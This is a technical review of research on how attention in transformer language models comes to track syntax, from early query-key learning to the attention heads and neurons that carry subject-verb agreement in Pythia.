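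The context table, C, covers longer distances. Its entry C_ij is the probability, averaged over positions, that the next word is i and a word picked at random from the preceding text is j, measured relative to the average for j. For "fish", the strongest context words include "pond", "lake" and "boat".

The early query-key matrix combines all three. Multiplying S by C gives a relevance table R, in which R_oj measures how often word j comes before word o or before words interchangeable with o. Since "were" often follows the same words as "are", sentences in which "keys" comes before "were" also increase the relevance of "keys" to "are". At each position in the training text, the formula takes each available word's relevance to the actual next word, subtracts the average relevance of all the available words, and divides by the number of available words. It adds the result to the matrix entry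 with the current word as query and that available word as key.

Suppose the relevance to "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are" is 0.6 for "keys" and 0.1 for each of the other four words. The average is 0.2, so the entry for "cabinet" and "keys" increases by (0.6 − 0.2)/5 = 0.08, and each of the other four entries decreases by 0.02. Averaged over a whole corpus, an entry measures how much more useful one word is than the other words in the context for predicting what follows a given word. The model's preference for each distance develops from the same quantities, grouped by distance instead of by word.

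The tables also determine the order in which the matrices change. If every matrix starts at zero, the first training step changes only the output matrix, which becomes a multiple of B. The value matrices first change in the second step and the query-key matrices in the third. After s steps with learning rate η, the predicted matrices are

output: sη B

values: ½ s(s − 1) η² CᵀBᵀ

query-key: [3 (s choose 4) + 2 (s choose 3)] η⁴ Q

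where Q is the table of averaged entries just described. After five steps with a learning rate of 0.005, the multipliers are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. They multiply different tables, so they are not a direct comparison of size, but the query-key matrix clearly starts far behind. The formula is the same in every layer, so any differences between layers must develop later.

### How well the formula fits trained models

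Im and colleagues tested the formula on a three-layer model of this design, trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. They compared each trained matrix with the formula's prediction for it using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices differ only in scale. At a low learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. At a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 for all matrices after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

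This test matters because the mathematical guarantee is weak. For a model of this size and the lower learning rate, the theorem covers only about five steps, and its margin of error for the query-key matrix is larger than the predicted matrix. The close fit is therefore mainly an experimental finding.

The model still predicted poorly when the comparison ended. At the higher learning rate, the loss had fallen from 8.00, which corresponds to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, which corresponds to guessing among about 210. The query-key matrices already reflected which words go together by then, but this information had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Removing the predicted component from one of these matrices raised the loss to at most 5.36. Doing the same to a value matrix raised it to between 6.19 and 6.53, and doing so to the output matrix raised it to 8.29.

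Im and colleagues then tested a realistic model, Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward blocks and many attention heads per layer. They ran each vocabulary token by itself through the model and used the resulting vectors to turn each layer's query and key matrices into a table of scores between tokens, averaged over the layer's heads. They then checked whether tokens with similar scores in this table also had similar entries in Q, which they computed from 100,000 samples of web text.

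Early in training, the agreement was very strong in every layer except the first. It then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Among the individual attention heads examined in layers 2, 13 and 24, those in layer 2 were slowest to develop the predicted pattern, and those in layer 13 were the first to become clearly different from one another. Syntactic attention in trained models is also often strongest in the middle layers, but the test does not show whether the heads that diverge in layer 13 become syntactic.

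The comparison measures only whether the model groups words as the formula does, and two models can group words in the same way but match the groups to each other differently. Also, because each token went through the model alone, the vectors contain nothing about the rest of a sentence, so the test could not have detected a match that depends on a word's role.

### Why a word class is not a role

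A word class, such as noun or past-tense verb, groups words that can fill similar slots. The interchangeability table approximates these classes using only neighboring words. A syntactic role, by contrast, is a relation between one word and another in a particular clause. In "The dog chased the cat", both nouns follow "the", and nothing in the table shows which one is the subject. Swapping the two nouns reverses their roles without changing their classes.

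The words most interchangeable with "they" in TinyStories refer to characters and things. Many of them, such as "she", "he", "Lily" and "Tom", are often subjects. But the group isn't limited to subjects, even though English has separate forms such as "they" and "them". It includes "her", which is never the subject of an ordinary sentence, and three of its other words, "it", "Lily" and "Tom", can also be objects.

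The early attention scores have the same limitation. In both "The keys to the cabinet" and "She put the keys in the cabinet", "keys" comes three words before "cabinet", so an early query-key matrix plus a preference for certain distances gives it the same score. But "keys" in the first phrase is the subject of a verb still to come. In the second, it is the object of "put", and attending to it does not help predict the form of a later verb.

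A word can have more than one role in a sentence, so its role can't be a fixed label. In "She lost the keys that open the door", "keys" is the object of "lost", and it also determines the form of "open". A query for the verb after "that" has to match "keys" even though it is the object of the main clause. The match must therefore depend on the structure around both words, including which verb the model is about to predict.

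Word classes still help build such a match. An early layer could record at the position of "keys" that the word is a noun, that no verb has come before it, and that it doesn't follow a preposition. A key vector in a later layer could combine these facts into something close to "possible subject". The formula by Im and colleagues can't describe this step, because it gives every occurrence of a word the same vector.

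### The sudden appearance of syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) looked for when attention begins to follow grammar. They trained BERT from three random initializations and saved checkpoints during training. For each checkpoint, they found the attention head that best matched each dependency relation and combined the results into one attachment score, following Clark and colleagues. They call this match between attention and dependencies "syntactic attention structure." They also tested each checkpoint on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

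In every run, the attachment score stayed low at first, then rose abruptly and leveled off. The loss fell steeply at the same time, around 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply only after the attachment score had jumped. Scores that count only the top choice can make gradual progress look sudden, so Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements with attention weights and sentence probabilities, and both changes were still abrupt.

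The order suggests that syntactic attention helps the model learn grammar, but some other change could cause both. Across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights and data order, those with higher attachment scores did not do better on BLiMP. Removing attention heads from a finished model wouldn't show whether it needed them to learn grammar. The rest of the model may have adapted to those heads, so it might fail without them even if it could have learned grammar another way. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training.

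### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

To do this, they ran a parser on the training text and added a term to the loss:

L = L_masked + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

γ is a sum over all pairs of words in a dependency relation. Each pair contributes the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives in one direction, plus the largest in the other direction. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. In another version, the penalty applied only for the first 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. Lower loss is better, and chance on BLiMP is 50%.

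| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP (%), 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP (%), 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented the jump in the attachment score, and the sharp rise on BLiMP did not follow. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. When they suppressed it only temporarily, the jump shifted and the rise on BLiMP still came after it, which supports a causal link. But their conclusion is too strong for BLiMP as a whole, because the suppressed models still scored well above chance.

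Promoting syntactic attention produced little or no gain on BLiMP and made word prediction much worse. The two-point difference at 300,000 steps is within the variation between runs. This suggests that more attention to grammatical neighbors does not always improve grammar. The reward may have forced heads to attend to these words even when other words were more useful for prediction.

The suppressed models learned a different strategy, and their loss began to drop at about 6,000 steps, before the jump in ordinary training. They attended less to nearby words and first became better at using long stretches of context, which suggests they relied more on the general topic of a passage than on local structure. This strategy seems to compete with syntactic attention. After a penalty of 3,000 steps, the jump came earlier and was larger than usual, but after a long penalty it never came. Lifting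 the penalty midway through the early loss drop produced the worst models. The small benefit of brief suppression disappeared with longer training.

The penalty also removes much of the model's local attention, because many grammatically related words are neighbors, as in "the keys". This loss could partly explain the lower BLiMP scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be a structure closely tied to syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. Penalizing attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help separate the two explanations.

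### The same measurements in next-token models

Aoyama and Wilcox repeated the measurement in three sizes of Pythia, from 70 to 410 million parameters, and in small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves. In Pythia, the attachment score jumped at around 512 million training tokens, and the BLiMP score rose sharply right afterward. In a two-layer GPT-2, the attachment score jumped between 16 and 64 million tokens. The timing of the jump depends on training steps as well as tokens, so models trained with smaller batches can reach it on less text.

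The GPT-2 results don't fit this order neatly. BLiMP scores began climbing at about 4 million tokens, paused at around 32 to 64 million, when the attachment score was jumping, and then climbed again. Some of what BLiMP measures therefore develops before syntactic attention, perhaps from the kind of word associations that Im and colleagues describe. No one has traced those associations and syntactic attention through the same training run, so it is unclear whether the later attention heads build on the associations or replace them.

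Aoyama and Wilcox mainly studied how well language models predict how fast people read. People usually take longer to read a word to which a model assigns low probability. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the models' predictions of reading speed improve early in training and then get worse, with the turning point close to the jump in syntactic attention. Induction heads appear at about the same stage, so either they or the jump in syntactic attention could be responsible for the change.

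To find out, the researchers removed one attention head at a time and recorded how the fit to reading times changed. If syntactic heads caused the decline, removing them should have improved the fit more than removing other heads. It did in some GPT-2 models. In Pythia, the relationship tended to go the other way, and none of the correlations remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They measured only the fit to reading times, so these removals provide no evidence about grammar.

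In their training experiment, they added the penalty on syntactic attention to the next-token loss of a two-layer GPT-2, at two strengths. With the weaker penalty, the attachment score rose briefly and then sank almost to zero. With the stronger one, it hardly rose at all. From the point in training where the jump would have occurred without a penalty, models trained with a stronger penalty scored lower on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The penalized models tended to fit human reading times better, so attention that helps a model with grammar doesn't necessarily make its predictions more like those of human readers.

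The fall in BLiMP scores extends the result from BERT to next-token training, but the causal mask makes it harder to interpret there. The penalty covers attention from a verb back to its subject, which comes too late to help choose the verb. It mostly doesn't cover attention to the subject from the word just before the verb, which does help. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the parser that Aoyama and Wilcox used makes "cabinet" depend on "to" and "to" depend on "keys", so the model can attend from "cabinet" to "keys" without any penalty. The same is true of attention from "hall" to "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are".

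The penalty can therefore leave the most useful link for agreement untouched while blocking links that help in other ways, such as one that marks "hall" as part of a prepositional phrase. BLiMP also tests many kinds of grammar besides subject-verb agreement. The experiment supports the claim that attention between related words helps next-token models learn grammar, but it doesn't identify the heads that find a subject before its verb. Those heads may also change after the jump, just as the agreement circuit in Pythia reorganizes later in training.

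## Why models that predict equally well can attend differently

The next-token loss depends only on a model's predictions, so two models that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if they compute those predictions differently. Their query and key matrices may contain different numbers and still produce identical attention weights. The attention weights may also differ, with one model concentrating on the subject and another spreading its attention over the whole phrase. A syntactic pattern in a trained model may therefore be just one of many that would give the same loss.

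### Different queries and keys, identical attention

An attention head's scores don't change if an invertible matrix A multiplies W_Q and its transposed inverse multiplies W_K, because A cancels in the product:

(A W_Q)ᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Suppose the query at "cabinet" is (1, 1), the key at "keys" is (2, 0) and the key at "cabinet" is (0, 1). Without the scaling by √d, the scores are 2 for "keys" and 1 for "cabinet". One choice of A turns the query into (1, 0) and the keys into (2, 0) and (1, 1), which leaves both scores unchanged. But the angle between the keys has changed from 90 to 45 degrees, and the query's second coordinate has changed from 1 to 0. So neither a single coordinate nor the angle between two keys shows what the attention head has learned.

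Some properties stay the same for every choice of A. If W_Q maps a direction of the residual stream to zero, so does A W_Q. If a linear probe can separate the keys of subjects from those of objects, another linear probe can separate them after the change. But a plot in which the keys of subjects form a tight cluster may look quite different for an equivalent pair of matrices.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for almost all weights, two attention layers without rotary encoding that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their heads, in this choice of A for each head, and in a similar choice for the value and output matrices. Adding position vectors to the input doesn't change this result, because the layer itself stays the same.

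Rotary encoding removes most of this freedom. Its distance-dependent rotation acts on pairs of numbers, at a different speed for each pair. This rotation stands between the query and the key, so A cancels only if it commutes with the rotation at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that A can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately, with a block of the form

[a −b; b a]

For queries of 256 numbers, rotary encoding cuts the free choices per attention head from 65,536 numbers to 256. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates a model's weights so that they take up less memory, does not rotate queries and keys because so little freedom remains. Researchers can meaningfully ask whether a match with subjects uses the slowly rotating pairs, which change little with distance, or the fast ones, although the axes within each pair are still arbitrary.

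Training may also narrow the choice of query and key matrices. Vashisht and Ramaswamy show that if W_Q W_Qᵀ equals W_K W_Kᵀ at the start, training in very small steps keeps them equal. Among the changes that leave attention scores the same, only rotations and reflections preserve this balance, so the angles between keys would have a fixed meaning even without rotary encoding. Real models start only roughly balanced, and optimizers such as Adam don't preserve the balance exactly.

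Tran and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between trained models comes from this freedom. They retrained the first attention layer of image and text classifiers from different random starts and averaged the weights of two copies, which raised the loss. Matching only the order of the heads left 62 to 91% of the increase. Also re-expressing the matrices inside each head left only 7 to 12%, so most of the difference was in how the copies expressed their attention. But when they retrained whole language models on large text collections, no matching they tried removed the increase. Those models may really work differently, although a better matching could exist.

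### Sharp and diffuse attention with the same predictions

A model can make up for weak attention with strong values. Suppose plural nouns have a value of +2.5 and singular nouns −2.5. With 90% of the attention on "keys" and 10% on "cabinet", the attention head's output is 2. If the values are +10 and −10, a 60–40 split also gives 2, and so the same probability for "are". The second model would be more confident than the first on "The keys to the cabinets", where both nouns are plural. Once "cabinet" gets more attention than "keys", however, stronger values make the error worse.

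Vashisht and Ramaswamy studied which of these solutions training reaches. They trained one-layer models in four designs, with the query and key matrices either separate or merged into one, and likewise for the output and value matrices. As in their theory, only some tokens in each sequence revealed which of four classes the sequence belonged to. All four designs learned to predict the next token almost perfectly. The two with a merged output-value matrix put most of their attention on the revealing tokens. The standard design, with four separate matrices, often predicted correctly while giving those tokens little attention. Raising the learning rate of the queries and keys shifted attention toward the revealing tokens in all four designs.

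To find the reason, the researchers fixed the share of attention on the revealing tokens and trained only the output-value side. With separate output and value matrices, the loss fell almost to zero even when that share was 20%, and raising it beyond 40% helped little. Attention stops sharpening once the output-value side has solved the task. A merged matrix learned more slowly, so sharper attention continued to reduce the loss for longer.

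Their equations for the two strengths, μ_V for the output-value matrix and μ_QK for the query-key matrix, make this precise. If α is the share of attention on revealing tokens and there are M classes, the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(α μ_V) / (exp(α μ_V) + M − 1)

The loss depends only on the product α μ_V, so a small α with a large μ_V works as well as the reverse. As the predictions improve, the error shrinks exponentially and each further increase in μ_V takes longer. Over time t, the strengths therefore grow as

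μ_V ∼ log(1 + t),  μ_QK ∼ (η_QK / η_V) (log(1 + t))²

where η_QK and η_V are the learning rates of the two sides. The square appears because the growth of μ_QK relative to μ_V is proportional to μ_V itself. Between steps 100 and 10,000, the logarithm doubles and its square quadruples. These rates hold only while α stays clearly below 1.

The next table shows the equations' results for one of their simulation settings, with five classes, 50 possible revealing tokens for each class, and sequences of five revealing and 50 common tokens. The revealing tokens start with 9% of the attention. Each row describes the model when it gives the correct token a probability of 99%.

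| Query-key learning rate ÷ output-value learning rate | Attention on revealing tokens (%) | Output-value strength μ_V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 54 |
| 1 | 36 | 17 |
| 100 | 96 | 6 |

All three models have the same loss, but only the last one's attention weights would make it obvious which tokens matter.

### The test on subject-verb agreement

Vashisht and Ramaswamy then tried this on sentences from Linzen and colleagues' agreement corpus, using 100,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. The one-layer model classified each sentence as calling for a singular or a plural verb instead of predicting the next word, so every training example was about agreement. They trained it once with equal learning rates and once with the query and key rate multiplied by 100. The figures are averages over five runs.

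| Measure | Equal rates | Queries and keys 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Cases with attention concentrated on relevant words (%) | 41.67 | 76.85 |
| Average attention on relevant words (%) | 10 | 19 |
| Fall in probability when only the most-attended words remain | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Fall in probability when those words are missing | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The second row counts cases in which relevant words received more than half the attention. If that was true of 76.85% of cases, the average should be at least 38%, but it is 19%. The average comes from attention rollout, which treats the residual stream as attention from each position to itself, and this may explain the gap. The last two rows suggest that the sharper weights fall on words the model relies on, but the confidence intervals overlap.

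The article doesn't say which words counted as relevant. The subject is the obvious candidate, but in most sentences it is also the nearest noun. Linzen and colleagues' network reached about 95% accuracy on the corpus from the nouns alone, so a model could reach 92 or 93% without telling subjects from distractors. The experiment shows that the learning rate can change attention a great deal while barely affecting accuracy, but not that faster query-key learning makes attention more syntactic.

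It is also unclear which optimizer was used, since it is AdamW in the main text and plain gradient descent in the appendix. The effect appeared on other tasks too. In a six-layer model that answered questions about a text, the share of cases with concentrated attention rose from 13% to 43%. In hate speech detection, the share rose from 0% to 44% with one layer but only from 9% to 13% with four. Researchers look for syntax in models with many more layers.

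### Random and sparse attention in language models

Full language models also tolerate large changes to attention. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained models whose query and key matrices kept their random starting values. The loss was 3.16 on educational web text, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary model, and 3.07 on Wikipedia, compared with 2.78. These models still developed induction heads, because training could change the vectors that go into the frozen matrices. When Dong and colleagues fixed the attention weights themselves at random values, so that they no longer depended on the text, the loss rose to 4.08 on the web text and 3.73 on Wikipedia.

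So attention has to depend on the words, but W_Q and W_K don't have to be trained for that to happen. Dong and colleagues didn't test subject-verb agreement, so we don't yet know whether frozen matrices are good enough for finding subjects.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made attention much sparser in models that had already been trained. They gave every link between two positions a gate, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and key. They then trained the models further to reduce the number of open gates while holding the loss near a target.

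| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links still in use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target. In GPT-2, the average attention head ends up with far less than one link per position. An ordinary softmax can't produce this, because its weights must sum to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of such methods. The sparse links are enough after extra training, but the original model may have used different ones.

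The nearly equal losses also don't show that the sparse GPT-2 can still find subjects. If it always made verbs agree with the nearest noun, its loss would rise by only around 0.004 per token, well within the 0.02 that Draye and colleagues allowed.

### Matching brackets without looking for the partner

Nested brackets are a simple stand-in for nested clauses. After "[", the next closing bracket must be "]", because "[" is the only bracket still open. A program would normally keep the open brackets in a stack, a list from which it always removes the latest item. In the corresponding attention pattern, the model attends to the last bracket still open, much as it might attend to a subject that still lacks a verb.

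Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove that a transformer doesn't need this pattern. They consider two-layer models in which the first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth of nesting. To predict perfectly at any length, the second layer has to make each matched pair cancel out. For the query-key matrix, this means

(x − x′)ᵀ W_QK (y_open − y_close) = 0

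where x and x′ are the vectors of any two closing brackets, and y_open and y_close are those of a matched pair. In other words, the gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. If it weren't, one could insert more and more matched pairs until they drowned out the bracket that is still open.

A query-key matrix of zeros meets this condition and gives uniform attention. After "[", the value of "(" could add 1 to a counter for round brackets at depth two, and the value of ")" could subtract 1. These cancel, so the average contains only the square bracket at depth one, and the feed-forward block can predict "]". Wen and colleagues confirmed that models with uniform attention can learn the task to over 99% accuracy. For models that are only nearly optimal, they prove a weaker version in which matched pairs must approximately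 cancel.

Ordinary training doesn't favor the stack-like pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models, with one attention head per layer, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show stack-like attention. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when the first layer supplied each bracket's type and depth in a fixed form. Constraints elsewhere in a model can therefore make its attention more predictable.

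The models were less reliable on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. Models in which matched pairs canceled less well made more errors, and adding a training term that encouraged canceling improved accuracy. Canceling, a property of the whole computation, therefore predicted generalization even though the attention pattern didn't look like a parser.

These results mean we can't infer that a model has lost track of the subject just because no attention head focuses on it. But they don't show that transformers can do without structure. In the proof, the first layer already encodes how deeply each bracket is nested, which is much of parsing. Uniform attention in the second layer only moves that structure into the vectors and values. English also differs from brackets, since a noun inside a modifier has no matching partner to cancel its grammatical number.

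### Does attention explain a prediction?

A 2019 dispute raised the same problem for attention in general. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested mainly recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

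Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of word importance or determine the prediction. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 no relation. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that it is misleading to present the most-attended words as the reason for a prediction.

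Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Some of the tasks were also unsuitable, because fixing attention at uniform weights hardly reduced performance. On one news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

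They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, but their attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They also used each set of weights in a simple network that processed each word without its context. On the film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter.

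The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations and concede that alternative weights should concern anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention mechanism. Part of the remaining disagreement is over whether an explanation has to describe the actual computation or only give a plausible reason. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods for finding out which input words mattered, since they are designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the dispute as unlikely to end soon.

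For syntax, the dispute is about whether a model uses an attention link, not whether the link matches a grammatical relation. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention is hard to interpret in recurrent networks because each position already contains information from other words. Positions in a transformer also contain such information after the first layer. In "the keys to the cabinet", the information that "keys" is plural can reach "cabinet" through another word, such as "to", so someone looking at a map of the attention weights could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the subject.

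Attention weights may still explain subject-verb agreement better than they explain predictions about film reviews, where many words indicate the same answer. Jain and Wallace found that changing the weights did alter predictions when a few words were decisive, as in medical records that indicated diabetes. A verb's form similarly depends on one noun. A direct test, based on Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline, would be to make one attention head spread its attention evenly over "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether the model still prefers "are".

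## Attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb

Attention patterns alone can't show whether a model uses an attention head to choose between "are" and "is", so researchers also intervene on the model's activations. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson and colleagues intervened on individual neurons and left attention heads to later work. Yao and colleagues have since studied both neurons and attention heads in Pythia, following them through training.

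### Averaging out and swapping

Most of the experiments by Yao and colleagues use phrases such as "The guard near the doctors", in pairs that differ only in the subject's number. For each phrase, they compare the probabilities of a singular and a plural verb form, such as "is" and "are". The agreement gap is the average logarithm of the ratio:

G = average of log [p(correct form) / p(other form)]

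In the fully trained Pythia-1b, the gap is 3.48, so the correct form is typically about 32 times as likely as the other. If "guard" is replaced by "guards" and the two verb forms keep their places in the formula, the gap becomes −3.48.

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the researchers replace a head's output at the prediction position with its average over many phrases:

necessity = (G − G_averaged) / G

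Sufficiency measures how far the gap moves toward its value for the other phrase in the pair when they swap in the head's output from that phrase:

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

The most important head in the finished model is L13 H7 (attention head 7 in layer 13, counting both from zero). Averaging it out lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Swapping its output changes the gap to −1.25, a sufficiency of 68%. The model then gives the plural verb about 3.5 times the probability of the singular, although the subject in its input is still "guard".

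The two percentages are close because both estimate the head's share of the gap. Suppose a head adds h to the gap in one phrase of a pair and subtracts h in the other, whatever the rest of the model does. Averaging removes h from a gap of G, and swapping moves the gap by 2h out of a possible 2G, so both measures equal h/G. They can differ when components interact. For example, if a later head makes up for the loss of an earlier one, averaging out the earlier head understates its usual role.

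### Learned early, rerouted later

Up to step 512 of training, Pythia-1b preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so it chose the correct verb for both phrases in almost no pairs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, it did so in 99.0% of pairs. By the end of training, this had fallen to 94.8%, and the remaining errors were on phrases with a distractor of the opposite number.

The heads responsible for this behavior kept changing long after the model learned it. The table shows each head's necessity or sufficiency, whichever is lower.

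| Training step | L15 H7 (%) | L15 H2 (%) | L13 H7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 | 48 | below 2 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 31 | below 4 |
| 5,000 | 51 | 24 | 12 |
| 8,000 | 43 | 18 | 22 |
| 18,000 | 25 | 15 | 41 |
| 50,000 | 9 | 14 | 55 |
| 143,000 | 4 | 14 | 67 |

Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the agreement gap grew only from 3.21 to 3.48, but a head that had contributed almost nothing became the main one carrying the subject's number to the verb. The model thus made similar predictions with different attention at two points in its training, as two separately trained models can.

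The number of neurons involved also fell. Yao and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons at the subject's position by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the agreement gap. They then intervened on larger and larger sets of the top-ranked neurons until necessity and sufficiency both reached 50%. This took about 555 neurons at step 2,000, 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000. The count later rose to 41 and ended at 31, but the final set still included 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000.

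Many of the same neurons stayed important during training, but the head that carried their signal changed. To identify that head, Yao and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation twice, the second time holding fixed what one head received from it. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons worked mainly through L15 H7, and by the end mainly through L13 H7. The researchers don't know why this change happens, but they suggest that the early, diffuse solution acts as a scaffold for a more specialized one.

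### Ten versions of a smaller model

What happened in one model's training could be due to chance, so Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten Pythia-410m training runs with different random seeds. The median accuracy was 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. For each run, the table lists the leading head, the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores, and the number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures.

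| Seed | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, step 143,000 | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L22 H11 (70%) | L22 H11 (65%) | 766 | 12 |
| 1 | L19 H15 (90%) | L19 H15 (81%) | 462 | 6 |
| 2 | L23 H10 (49%) | L21 H9 (34%) | 345 | 48 |
| 3 | L23 H11 (56%) | L23 H0 (53%) | 491 | 30 |
| 4 | L17 H8 (94%) | L22 H6 (71%) | 446 | 255 |
| 5 | L20 H15 (80%) | L20 H15 (88%) | 477 | 29 |
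| 6 | L21 H6 (42%) | L22 H4 (56%) | 569 | 8 |
| 7 | L17 H3 (69%) | L17 H3 (51%) | 473 | 14 |
| 8 | L22 H7 (85%) | L16 H13 (49%) | 467 | 14 |
| 9 | L23 H1 (59%) | L16 H14 (32%) | 472 | 58 |

The number of neurons fell in all ten runs, but the leading head changed in only six. The runs also generally did not repeat Pythia-1b's growing reliance on one head. In eight of the ten, the leading head at the end scored lower than the leading head at step 2,000. The final leading heads are spread over layers 16 to 23 of a 24-layer model, so the head that carries number has no fixed location.

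Seeds 3 and 4 are unusual because their loss jumped suddenly during training. At the same points, the number of neurons needed rose sharply, and the new sets included almost none of the earlier neurons. Seed 3 kept its agreement accuracy and needed few neurons again by the end. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and relearned it, which may explain its final count of 255 neurons.

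Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already tracked subject-verb agreement and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Models of different sizes learned a task after training on similar amounts of text, and larger models used larger circuits. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and other heads began performing it.

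They concluded that the model's method stays the same when the heads change, but they tested this on a different task, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The results for Pythia-1b suggest that the method may change for agreement. At step 2,000, L15 H7 took the number signal almost entirely from the subject's position. By the end of training, L13 H7 had replaced it and took the signal from both the subject and the preposition, with the preposition having about half the subject's effect.

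### One attention head and 18 neurons

In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit, a set of components that together carry most of the signal. They chose 21 promising neurons, partly by hand, and removed the three that mattered least. The circuit has ten neurons at the subject's position in layers 1 to 12, then attention head L13 H7, then eight neurons at the prediction position in layers 14 and 15.

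On phrases not used to select it, this circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Intervening on L13 H7 and every feed-forward neuron in the same layers and positions, over 6,000 times as many neurons, raises these figures only to 83% and 88%. The remaining neurons seem to have little effect by themselves. When the researchers gave them activations from phrases with the opposite subject number and left the circuit unchanged, the gap stayed at 3.54.

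Tigges and colleagues describe agreement as a task that depends mostly on feed-forward blocks and involves little attention. This fits the small circuit, whose 18 neurons lie in nine different feed-forward blocks. An analysis that counts whole blocks and heads would therefore find nine blocks and one head.

The ten neurons at the subject detect plural nouns but barely distinguish singular nouns from other words. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports the same asymmetry in Pythia-70M. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a short list of features from a large learned dictionary. Almost all the number features it found on subject nouns were strong for plurals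 and weak for singulars. Removing such a feature from a plural subject usually changed the verb more than adding it to a singular one. The same was mostly true in Gemma 2 2B, but in Llama 3.1 8B adding the feature was often at least as effective.

At the prediction position, three of the eight neurons promote the correct verb form and five suppress it. Averaging out those five widens the gap between the correct and incorrect forms by about 25%, and nobody has explained what the five are for.

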